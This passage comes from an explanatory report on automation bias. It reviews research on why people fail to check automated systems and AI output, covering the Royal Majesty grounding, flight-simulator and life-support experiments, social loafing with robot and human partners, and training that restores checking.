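The bridge also had Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio stations on land. It showed the correct position after the grounding. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the GPS and thought of Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship ran aground, said that he did not normally use one to verify the other. The chief officer testified that he had compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. and found a difference of only about a mile. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with the GPS error, which had been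 building since the first hour of the voyage and reached 17 miles that night.

Other checks failed because they depended on the same receiver. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marked the start of the shipping lanes to Boston. He concluded that it was the buoy, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course. He could not confirm this by eye because of glare from the setting sun. When the master, who commanded the ship, asked whether he had seen the buoy, the chief officer said that the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar, but he did not mention that he had been unable to see it.

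The second officer took over at 8 p.m. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which ships in the shipping lanes could not normally see. Later they reported blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged these reports but did not act on them. He also told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

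The master came to the bridge twice during that watch. He did not verify the position himself, because his officers had reported both buoys and the map on the radar display showed the ship on its intended track. The officers' reports relied on the same GPS as the map, so they did not provide independent confirmation. People who trust a careful colleague may not realise that the colleague has relied only on the machine.

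Even allowing for Moray and Inagaki's objection, the officers should have compared the two navigation systems. Suppose the comparison took $5 worth of an officer's time and had an 80 percent chance of revealing a serious error if there was one. With $7 million at stake, it would be worthwhile if the chance of such an error were greater than about one in 1.1 million. The officers would have needed almost perfect confidence in the GPS to justify skipping the comparison, even without counting the danger to the passengers.

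The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation as one of several probable causes. The others were poor training by the cruise line, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. He had joined the company less than six weeks earlier and had never worked with such a system.

The accident also suggests a limit to what the flight simulation can show. People in the simulation monitored the gauges well when they had nothing else to do. Monitoring was a central part of the *Royal Majesty* officers' job, the weather was good, and nothing in the account suggests that they were overloaded. The program in the simulation, however, failed at least twice every ten minutes, and each session lasted half an hour. Long hours with a system that almost never fails may make people complacent even without competing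 work, although a single accident cannot establish this.

### Too much trust or too little time

People also skip checks when they know that a system makes errors but do not have time to look for them. Suppose the office worker correctly believes that 2 percent of invoices are wrong, but an urgent deadline raises the cost of a check from $5 to $12. The check would still save only $8, so skipping it is sensible, and telling the worker the true error rate would not change that. Correct information would help the worker who believed that the error rate was 0.5 percent, but extra time might not.

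Both workers leave the same record of unchecked invoices, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour alone how much they trust the system. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies in which people relied on poor automation despite reporting low trust in it, particularly when their workload was high.

The flight simulation is one way to separate the two causes. People monitored the gauges well when they had no other task and badly when they had two others, which points to limited attention. But when everyone had the same three tasks, people with a varying program still caught more faults than people with a constant one. Workload cannot explain that difference, so it must come from how people regarded the program or how they had learned to watch it. These results suggest that employers should give people more time to check,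 but that more time may not be enough.

Checking everything conscientiously can also cause problems. Prinzel found that people's confidence in their ability to monitor a system made them less prone to complacency, but it also limited the strategies they used to manage their workload and made other lapses of awareness more likely.

Lack of time is a more important explanation for reduced checking when people use fast AI systems, which can produce work faster than people can read it. For example, developers at a software firm might propose twice as many code changes after they start using AI, while the share of changes that the firm later reverses stays the same. If the total time for review does not grow, reviewers have half as long for each change, however much they trust the AI.

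The steady share of reversals would be encouraging but weak evidence about checking. A firm reverses a change only after someone finds a problem with it, so if people checked less, more faults could stay in the code without raising the number of reversals. With twice as many changes, a steady share would also mean about twice as many reversals. The counts of direct edits in Ju and Aral's advertising experiment are also weak evidence about checking.

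The firm could learn more by planting known faults in a sample of changes. It could give some reviewers twice as long for each change, tell others how often the AI's code is wrong, and change nothing for a third group. If only the extra time helps reviewers find more of the faults, they were probably short of time. If the information helps as well, at least some of them had been trusting the AI too much.

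## Accepting wrong outputs and missing absent warnings

A person who doesn't check a system's output can make two kinds of error when that output is wrong. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not report it, as when an inspector passes a cracked circuit board that the robot left unmarked. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when a pilot responds to a false fire warning by shutting down a healthy engine whose gauges read normal.

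Omission errors are usually harder to guard against. A warning shows people where to look, but without one, a problem could be anywhere. Suppose a robot inspects 1,000 boards, 20 of them defective, and marks 18 of the defective boards and 49 good ones. A person rechecking the 67 marked boards will find a false alarm nearly three times in four, but will find a missed defect only about once in 470 when rechecking the 933 unmarked boards.

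People also learn about the two kinds of failure separately. Drnec and colleagues review research that uses "reliance" narrowly, to mean assuming that all is well when there is no alarm, and "compliance" to mean doing what an alarm recommends. People who notice that a system misses faults monitor it more often, while those who notice false alarms spend more time verifying each alarm before they respond. Making a system more sensitive reduces the opportunities for omission errors but creates more false alarms that someone might act on.

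### Students with and without an aid

In a 1999 paper, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick directly compared people with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone.

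Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always accurate. The other half had only the gauges and map. Of the 100 events in the session, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without an aid |
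|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 94% | 82% |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 59% | 97% |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 35% | About 100% |
| All events | 100 | 89% | 84% |

The unaided figure for wrong instructions can be calculated from that group's total score. For events without a prompt, the experimenters counted any response as correct because it showed the student had noticed the event. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports matching error rates from the published paper: 41 percent omission errors with the aid, 3 percent without it, and 65 percent commission errors.

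On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Yet only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six. Overestimating the aid's reliability therefore cannot explain most of the errors.

Students who made more errors of either kind agreed more strongly that the aid improved their accuracy and let them offload responsibility for the task, with correlations between .44 and .66. But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. The aid did not improve their joystick control, so there was no sign that they made good use of the attention they saved.

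### When agreement is sensible

Despite the errors, students did better overall with the aid than without it. A student who followed every prompt and never looked at the gauges would have scored 88 out of 100, better than the unaided average and almost as good as the aided one. A student who did as well as the aided group on correct prompts and as well as the unaided group on the other 12 events would have scored about 95. Compared with unaided students, aided students therefore got about 11 more events right when the prompts were correct and about six fewer when the aid failed.

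Accepting the 88 correct prompts was not a sign of bias. A study that reports only that people accept 90 percent of a system's outputs doesn't show whether they rely on it too much, because the system may be right 90 percent of the time and its users may know when it is wrong.

Rejecting outputs more often would not necessarily help. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) shows that an aid's value depends heavily on whether users can identify the situations in which it is likely to be wrong. If they can't, considering the advice but only sometimes accepting it is counterproductive. Suppose a worker is right 80 percent of the time and a system 94 percent. If the worker replaces a random quarter of the system's answers with their own, accuracy falls to 90.5 percent. Overriding the system helps only in cases where the worker is more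 likely than the system to be right.

To measure the harm from wrong outputs, researchers need to know how accurate people are with correct advice, with wrong advice and with none, ideally on the same cases. An aid then improves average accuracy if:

(1 − e) × G > e × H

In Skitka's experiment, people gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy when the aid was right and lost about 52 when it failed. The aid would therefore have helped overall as long as it failed in fewer than about 20 percent of events, and it failed in 12 percent.

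This is a rough estimate. The unaided students did better on the 12 critical events than on the other 88, so the two sets may not have been equally difficult. People would also behave differently with a less reliable aid. And the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which would be a poor assumption in a cockpit.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots make commission errors too. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment in which pilots of aircraft with computerised displays flew simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today describes simulator trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alert system gave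 a false engine fire warning.

Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without further signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' memories may explain the contradiction. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots in the 1998 experiment and a later one "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present, and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it more likely by leading pilots to see what they expect.

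The pilots may have believed during the flight that they were following their own rule, or they may have formed the memory only when asked to explain their decision. Either way, a person's sincere statement that they checked an output is weak evidence that they did. Phantom memory might also explain why the chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* testified that the ship's two navigation systems had almost agreed, although the GPS must already have been far off.

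The false alarm shows how pilots respond to a machine's warning, but nobody tested how they would respond to the same warning from a colleague. In a separate study mentioned by Aviation Today, 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists. That suggests the equipment made a difference, but the study compared it with a checklist, not with a human partner who makes a false report.

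### Seeing the evidence and missing it

People who make commission errors may never look at the contrary evidence, or may see it and give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a plane after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose between the two 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

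Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, and the average was 0.01. Some students favoured one source, but most chose whichever was more reliable. In a similar scenario about a car, 69 other students averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulation had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking and discounting them.

If that were the whole explanation, anyone who looked at the contrary evidence should have avoided the error. But people given the scenarios had no other tasks, and they were shown both pieces of evidence and told how reliable each was. At work, people have to find the evidence and recognise what it means.

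In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people looked at before they followed wrong advice. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Most had an aid that diagnosed faults, and a control group had none. To verify a diagnosis, students had to click on particular readings, each shown for ten seconds. The computer's log showed whether they had opened every reading they needed.

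When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven had not finished checking, but 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. The students had trained thoroughly, and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis, so the 11 probably did not have trouble understanding them.

The time students spent on each reading suggests a better explanation. Those who caught the error spent much longer on the readings than they did when a diagnosis was correct, while those who missed it spent no extra time, even when they had opened the contradictory readings. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that people keep up the routine of checking but stop paying attention to what they find.

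In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what they had seen. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four of the other five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was actually much lower.

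Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and that student could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Five people are too few to show how common each kind of error is. The students also answered after making their decision, so some might have seen the low reading and then misremembered it, much as the pilots remembered evidence of a fire. But the viewing times in the first experiment, which do not depend on memory, also suggest inattention. Employers therefore cannot be sure that a reviewer took in what the relevant documents said, even if a log shows that the reviewer opened them all.

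The second experiment also tested the effect of an earlier failure. Half the students had received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

After an early failure, students' trust slowly returned to about its original level, but they continued to check more. They opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for students who had not experienced an early failure. A trust rating taken late in the session would not have shown much of this change in behaviour.

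### Wrong suggestions in medicine

In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), experience seems to have partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. But even very experienced radiologists rated only 46 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 percent when it was right. The experiment had only 27 radiologists, so the size of the difference between experience groups is uncertain.

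Those figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones and do not include readings without a suggestion. Correct suggestions could therefore account for part of the gap by raising accuracy. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 70 percent correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 24 percentage points instead of 36.

According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), Tsai and others found that, compared with no advice, correct computer advice made physicians more accurate at reading electrocardiograms and wrong advice made them far less accurate. The wrong advice must therefore have led physicians to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Accurate aids improved the pilots'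 decisions, while inaccurate aids made them worse than unaided decisions.

Even when people are less accurate with an aid than without it, the drop does not show why they made the errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can be misleading for omission errors with alerting systems, because these errors can have several causes. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow might reasonably treat the absence of a computer mark as evidence that it is harmless. Marks elsewhere on the image might also draw the radiologist's attention away from the shadow. Training people to be more suspicious might not help in either case, and Alberdi et al. warn that the usual remedies, such as training and changes in procedure, do not address every cause.

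### Checking suggestions attributed to AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a common use of current AI, in which a model extracts data from documents and people correct its work. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They attributed each figure to "the AI" in the instructions, but had chosen the figures themselves and based the errors on mistakes that language models had made in the same kind of task.

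The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven, of which four were wrong. How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the suggestion | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

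Many people who accepted errors of definition may not have understood the rules, so the low figure for these errors is weaker evidence of overreliance than it looks. One correct suggestion required people to understand two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent judged it correctly. The others rejected a correct figure, so they cannot have been deferring to the AI, and they probably did not understand the rule.

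The easier errors are better evidence of weak checking, since about one person in five accepted a figure that a careful look at the table would have ruled out. But tired or hurried people make copying errors even without AI, and the experiment cannot show how many they would have made here because no group extracted the figures without suggestions.

Among the 1,230 people who had completed a survey of their attitudes towards AI at least a week earlier, those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

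The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose sceptics catch five more of every 100 wrong suggestions than other reviewers do, but also reject five more of every 100 correct ones. When four suggestions in seven are wrong, as in this experiment, their scepticism slightly improves accuracy. If only 5 percent were wrong, the same behaviour would lower accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Sceptics may therefore be better reviewers than others when a system is often wrong but worse when it is usually right, at least when both kinds of error matter equally.

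Whether the first three suggestions were correct or wrong made no meaningful difference to later performance. An early failure did have a lasting effect in the life-support experiment, but there a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students could tell that the aid had failed. People checking emissions figures apparently had to find the errors themselves, and those who missed them had no reason to become more careful.

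Participants were slightly less likely to reject a suggestion, whether wrong or correct, if rejecting it meant they had to enter the right figure themselves. This extra work did not make them less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who did not have to enter a figure, and the difference disappeared in the researchers' statistical model.

### The same wrong advice from a person

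These experiments on students, pilots, radiologists and online workers show that an automated system's errors can mislead people. None of them had a group that received the same wrong information from a human partner, so they don't show whether a person's errors would mislead people less.

To explain these errors, Skitka and her colleagues pointed to social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, and to the tendency to obey authority, according to Aviation Today. Psychologists first studied both in groups of people, so if either explains the errors, a trusted colleague should be able to cause them too.

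Researchers often cite two experiments by Jaap Dijkstra and others as evidence that machines are more persuasive than people. Both used expert systems, programs that draw conclusions using rules taken from human specialists. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice supported by the same arguments but attributed to either an expert system or a human. People considered the expert system more objective and rational than the human. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as formal rules.

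Such beliefs could lead people to check less, because an easy problem with an objective answer seems to need less checking. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999), 36 of 71 participants agreed with the system's wrong advice every time. They reported less mental effort than the others, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the system and hardly studied its advice. Their poor recall resembles that of the students who looked at the life-support readings without taking them in.

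Logg and colleagues summarise these experiments more strongly. They write that people agreed more with an argument when it was labelled as the work of an expert system instead of a person, and that they kept this preference after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. But the abstract of the 1998 paper reports what people thought of the advisors, not how often they accepted wrong advice. The abstract of the 1999 paper compares people who always agreed with those who sometimes disagreed, and mentions no human advisor. Together, the abstracts show that people consider expert systems objective and that many accept the systems' errors, but not that people accept more errors from a machine than from a person.

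Experiments that attributed wrong advice to both automated and human sources give mixed results. When Bogert and colleagues doubled the correct number in their crowd-counting task, people reduced the weight they gave the algorithm's advice slightly more than the weight they gave the crowd's. In Amiot and colleagues' survival quiz, where the assistant disputed even correct answers, people gave in to the chatbot about twice as often as to the researcher, but the two also differed in speed and wording.

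Rieger and colleagues excluded 77 people for copying an obviously wrong recommendation. It would also help to know how many of them had a human advisor and how many had a machine. If most had a machine, that would support the idea that people are especially prone to accept errors from machines. An even split would suggest that people are about as likely to copy an obvious mistake from an expert colleague as from a machine.

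All three experiments concern commission errors, because the advisor always gave an answer. To compare omission errors, researchers must have a human and a machine leave the same problems unmarked, then count how many of those problems people find in each case.

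## Checking after a robot and checking after a colleague

In hospitals, nurses recalculate each other's drug doses and radiologists reread each other's mammograms. Psychologists who study such double checks worry about social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. If people check a robot's work poorly for the same reason, then they check less with any reliable partner, and replacing the robot with a colleague would not solve the problem.

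### Why people put in less effort

People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than on their own. They also do worse at mental work. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75 percent as many uses for a common object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when they watched a screen for brief flashes.

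People are most likely to loaf when nobody can tell how much each person has contributed, and when their own contribution seems dispensable. An inspector has less reason to worry about making errors if only the team's total is recorded, and can expect to find little when checking after an excellent colleague. Easy tasks also encourage loafing, because the second person is so obviously repeating work already done. With a weak partner, people sometimes work harder to compensate.

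Checking less can be sensible after a colleague who catches nearly every error, as it can after a reliable machine. Checking less because nobody will know is harder to defend, since anonymity doesn't change how many errors are left to find.

How carefully people check a partner's work seems to depend more on what they see of that work than on what they hear about the partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises an experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when that reviewer was less reliable. In a simulated search for flaws in copper parts, Bertović told some inspectors that they were working after a highly experienced colleague. This did not change how many flaws they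 found, probably because they could see that the colleague had caught only 66 percent.

*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, extends the idea of social loafing to machines. It uses "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to analyse them, which is close to automation bias. Demonstrating social loafing in the original sense requires a comparison with people working alone, which the circuit-board experiment in Berlin provides.

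### The robot inspector in Berlin

Cymek and colleagues took care to make their robot seem like a partner. Participants watched Panda, an industrial robot arm with a webcam in its gripper, pause above one circuit board after another as if to photograph it. They then worked behind a partition for about 90 minutes and could hear the arm moving during the first part of the session. The robot did not actually inspect any boards, and the experimenters had prepared the marks attributed to it. The solo group saw the same demonstration but believed the robot was inspecting different boards.

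Each quarter of the session had 80 images containing 24 defects, which were cracked capacitors, scratches or soldering faults. Participants with the robot had to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. Nobody received feedback.

Both groups uncovered about nine tenths of the board surface throughout. They spent about 19 seconds on each image in the first quarter and 11 seconds by the end. Both strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search and said they felt responsible for the task. By these measures, neither group loafed, but the solo group found on average about one more of the five critical defects.

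The experiment cannot show when the groups diverged, because the people working with the robot had no missed defects to find until the last quarter. The area they searched shrank slightly faster than the solo group's, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .18). Their attention may have faded gradually or been lower from the start.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants kept moving the mouse as usual but thought less about what they saw, like the students who opened the life-support readings without taking them in. The solo group searched just as fast, so searching too fast cannot explain the difference. Cymek and colleagues also cite a study in which most airline pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

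This "looking but not seeing" explanation is plausible, but the experimenters did not measure attention, and they recommend recording brain activity in future studies. Two other explanations fit the results. By the last quarter, people in the solo group had found dozens of defects, while those with the robot had never seen it miss one. Baggage screeners and radiologists tend to overlook rare targets even when they work alone, so the rarity of unmarked defects might have been enough to cause the difference. Participants might also have seen a faint scratch and judged it harmless because the robot had not marked it.

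The statistical evidence is weak too. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. Participants had also signed up for either a "human–robot-collaboration study" or a "visual-inspection study", so the groups may have differed from the start.

Onnasch and Panayotidis compared human and robot partners directly in *Social Loafing with Robots* (2020), but in a task that involved no checking. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls beside a human or a robot. In one round the partners worked separately, and in another they put their bags in a shared box. The researchers expected more loafing with the robot, because people feel less pressure to justify their performance to a machine. The number of bags and errors did not depend on the partner, although people said they tried least when they shared a box with the robot. In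 Berlin, by contrast, performance differed but reported effort did not.

### What a second check should add

A second check is valuable because the miss rates of independent checks multiply. If two inspectors each catch 80 percent of defects, the first misses 200 out of 1,000 and the second catches 160 of those, leaving 40. If the second inspector loafs and catches only 60 percent, the pair misses 80, which is twice as many but still far fewer than the 200 the first inspector would miss alone.

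The benefit can disappear if both partners loaf. Two inspectors who each catch 55 percent of defects miss about 20 percent together, the same as one inspector who catches 80 percent. The political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that larger teams can do even worse. Suppose one inspector working alone catches 80 percent, and each additional inspector lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points. Two inspectors then catch 88 percent of defects, but four catch 82 percent and five only 67 percent.

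The multiplication also assumes that the partners miss defects independently. If one defect in ten is too faint for any human to see, two people who each catch 80 percent overall will miss about 11 percent together, even if neither loafs. A robot and a person may share fewer blind spots. According to Cymek and colleagues, robotic vision systems sometimes miss very fine cracks or mistake dust for a crack, and people can often tell the difference. A person who loafs a little after a robot could therefore still add more than a diligent colleague who shares the first inspector's blind spots.

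### Two people monitoring one machine

When two people monitor the same machine, each can rely on the other as well as on the machine. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored a program that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. They could fully verify a diagnosis by opening two readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same program and that only their joint result counted.

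People working alone fully verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner verified 85. Those working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Between them, the two partners in a pair verified 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person did alone. If both partners had checked as often as the people working alone and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137.

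That experiment could not measure how many errors people miss, because the program made none. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured how many failures people found. Participants who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only a joint evaluation made fewer checks than solo operators and found 25 percent fewer failures, so their teams did no better than one person alone. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment monitored about as well as solo operators, and their teams did better than individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had earlier found a similar effect of expected feedback in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013).

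These results are good evidence that anonymity can reduce checking. Everyone monitored the same kind of automation, so differences in its reliability cannot explain why one group checked less. The results also complicate the study of trust in machines, because someone who neglects a machine's output may be relying on a colleague to check it. The master of the *Royal Majesty* relied on his officers in this way when he accepted their reports about the buoys.

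### The second of two inspectors

Cymek's 2024 experiments are closer to the Berlin robot task. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. There were 36 Es in 320 images, and a coloured frame put them under mild time pressure.

The first experiment had 60 participants, and partners did not see each other's marks. Neither the first nor the second inspector searched less than people who worked alone. Pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for one person alone. Two people working independently would have found about 65 percent between them, so the pairs lost nothing by working as a team.

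In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks showed every target in the first three quarters of the session but none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 |
| Share of image searched | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
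| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than solo inspectors. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors took longer than solo inspectors, perhaps because they knew a colleague would see their marks. The number of targets found did not differ significantly between the three groups. The experiment therefore does not show that people loaf after a reliable colleague, although with about 20 people in each group it could have missed a moderate effect.

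The groups differed more clearly in false alarms. Second inspectors made significantly fewer than either of the other groups, so they may have been reluctant to add a mark where their partner had seen nothing. The same reluctance could have lowered the number of defects that people found after the robot. Cymek and colleagues did not analyse false alarms in the robot experiment, so they could not separate reluctance from inattention.

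Loafing was much stronger when people had other work to do. In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiments, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked far less than people working alone and missed more defects. They did not put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone. When they could not see their partner's results, they did not loaf. Workload had a similar effect in the flight simulation, where people worked with a machine.

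The two inspection experiments are hard to compare directly. Inspectors found 22 percent fewer of the critical defects after the robot than people working alone did, but only 5 percent fewer of the critical targets after the supposed colleague. However, the letters used as targets in the colleague experiment were much harder to find than the defects, so the solo inspectors' detection rates were very different in the two experiments. The colleague also stopped marking targets in the last quarter, whereas the robot still marked 19 defects out of 24. The sudden absence of marks could have warned people that something was wrong, and the second inspectors did search a slightly larger area at the end.

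### Crews with an unreliable aid

In aviation, a second crew member might catch an automated system's errors. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested this by comparing two-person crews with individuals. Skitka's NASA report appears to describe the same experiment, in which 48 students flew a simulation alone and 96 flew it in pairs. The pilot in each pair used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map and worked on multiplication problems.

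On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid did not announce, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If each co-pilot had checked independently and as well as the pilot, crews would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected improvements that large.

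Social loafing could explain why the crews gained so little, but the experimenters did not record how much each person monitored. The co-pilots also had sums to do, which may have distracted them from monitoring. And both crew members saw the same messages from the aid, so one wrong instruction could mislead them both. A related study with professional pilots used only two-person crews, so it shows that such crews also make these errors, but not whether pilots working alone make more of them.

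### How a robot may differ from a colleague

With both machines and human partners, people seem to check results less when the partner has a good record or when other tasks compete for their attention. Reduced checking is therefore unlikely to be specific to machines, but the size of the reduction could still depend on the partner.

A colleague can notice and resent a careless check, which may keep people attentive. People also tend to divide work evenly with a human partner, so they may feel obliged to do their share of the checking. But people might feel more responsible when working with a machine, and so check its work more carefully. In one experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people judged their own responsibility after a moral failure by their team. Those paired with an AI rated their responsibility at 47.8 on average, compared with 40.8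 for those paired with a human. However, they gave these ratings after something had gone wrong, and may not have felt the same way while they were working. In Skitka's earlier flight simulation, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors.

Professionals may also question a machine's findings more than a colleague's. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* describes a study in which a panel discussed suspicious mammograms and decided which women to recall for further examination. The panel recalled 57.2 percent of women when two radiologists had flagged the mammogram, but only 38.6 percent when one radiologist and an AI program had. Yet among the women recalled, 25 percent of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI had cancer, compared with 2.5 percent of those flagged by two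 radiologists. The two groups had different mammograms, so the panel may have been responding to the images rather than to who had flagged them. The comparison also concerns findings that a partner reported, and people might respond quite differently when a machine reports nothing.

The missing experiment would repeat the circuit-board task, telling some participants that the marks came from a robot and others that the same marks came from a colleague. Some people in each group would expect individual feedback, to test whether anonymity matters as much with a robot as with a person. Two other groups would work alone, one on the usual boards and one on boards with hardly any defects, to measure how much people miss just because defects are rare. The experiment would need far more than the 42 people in the Berlin analysis. If a colleague's marks lowered detection by half as much as the robot's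 did, researchers would need about 120 people in each partner group to have an 80 percent chance of finding the difference.

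## Measures that restore checking

People who check too little because they expect no errors can learn to expect them by encountering some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 on the simulated life-support system, in which an automated aid raises an alarm and proposes a diagnosis when a fault occurs. They told all 24 participants that the aid could fail, but gave only some of them wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not perfectly. They did not watch the system any more closely while the aid reported nothing, so the training had not taught them to doubt the absence of an alarm (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*).

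### Training with real failures

Bahner and colleagues then tried the opposite training on 23 engineering students. The experimenters warned everyone to cross-check the aid. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. These students recorded every fault they noticed, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how they had done, so they could not overlook the aid's failures.

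In the test that followed, the aid handled most of 14 faults correctly, but it raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last one. The researchers measured monitoring by counting how many readings students opened in the two minutes before each fault, when the aid showed nothing wrong. To measure how well students checked a diagnosis, they used a verification score:

Verification score = relevant readings opened / readings needed to confirm the diagnosis

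A student who needed five readings and opened three would score 0.6, which was also the average.

| | Met missed alarms in training | Only heard that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

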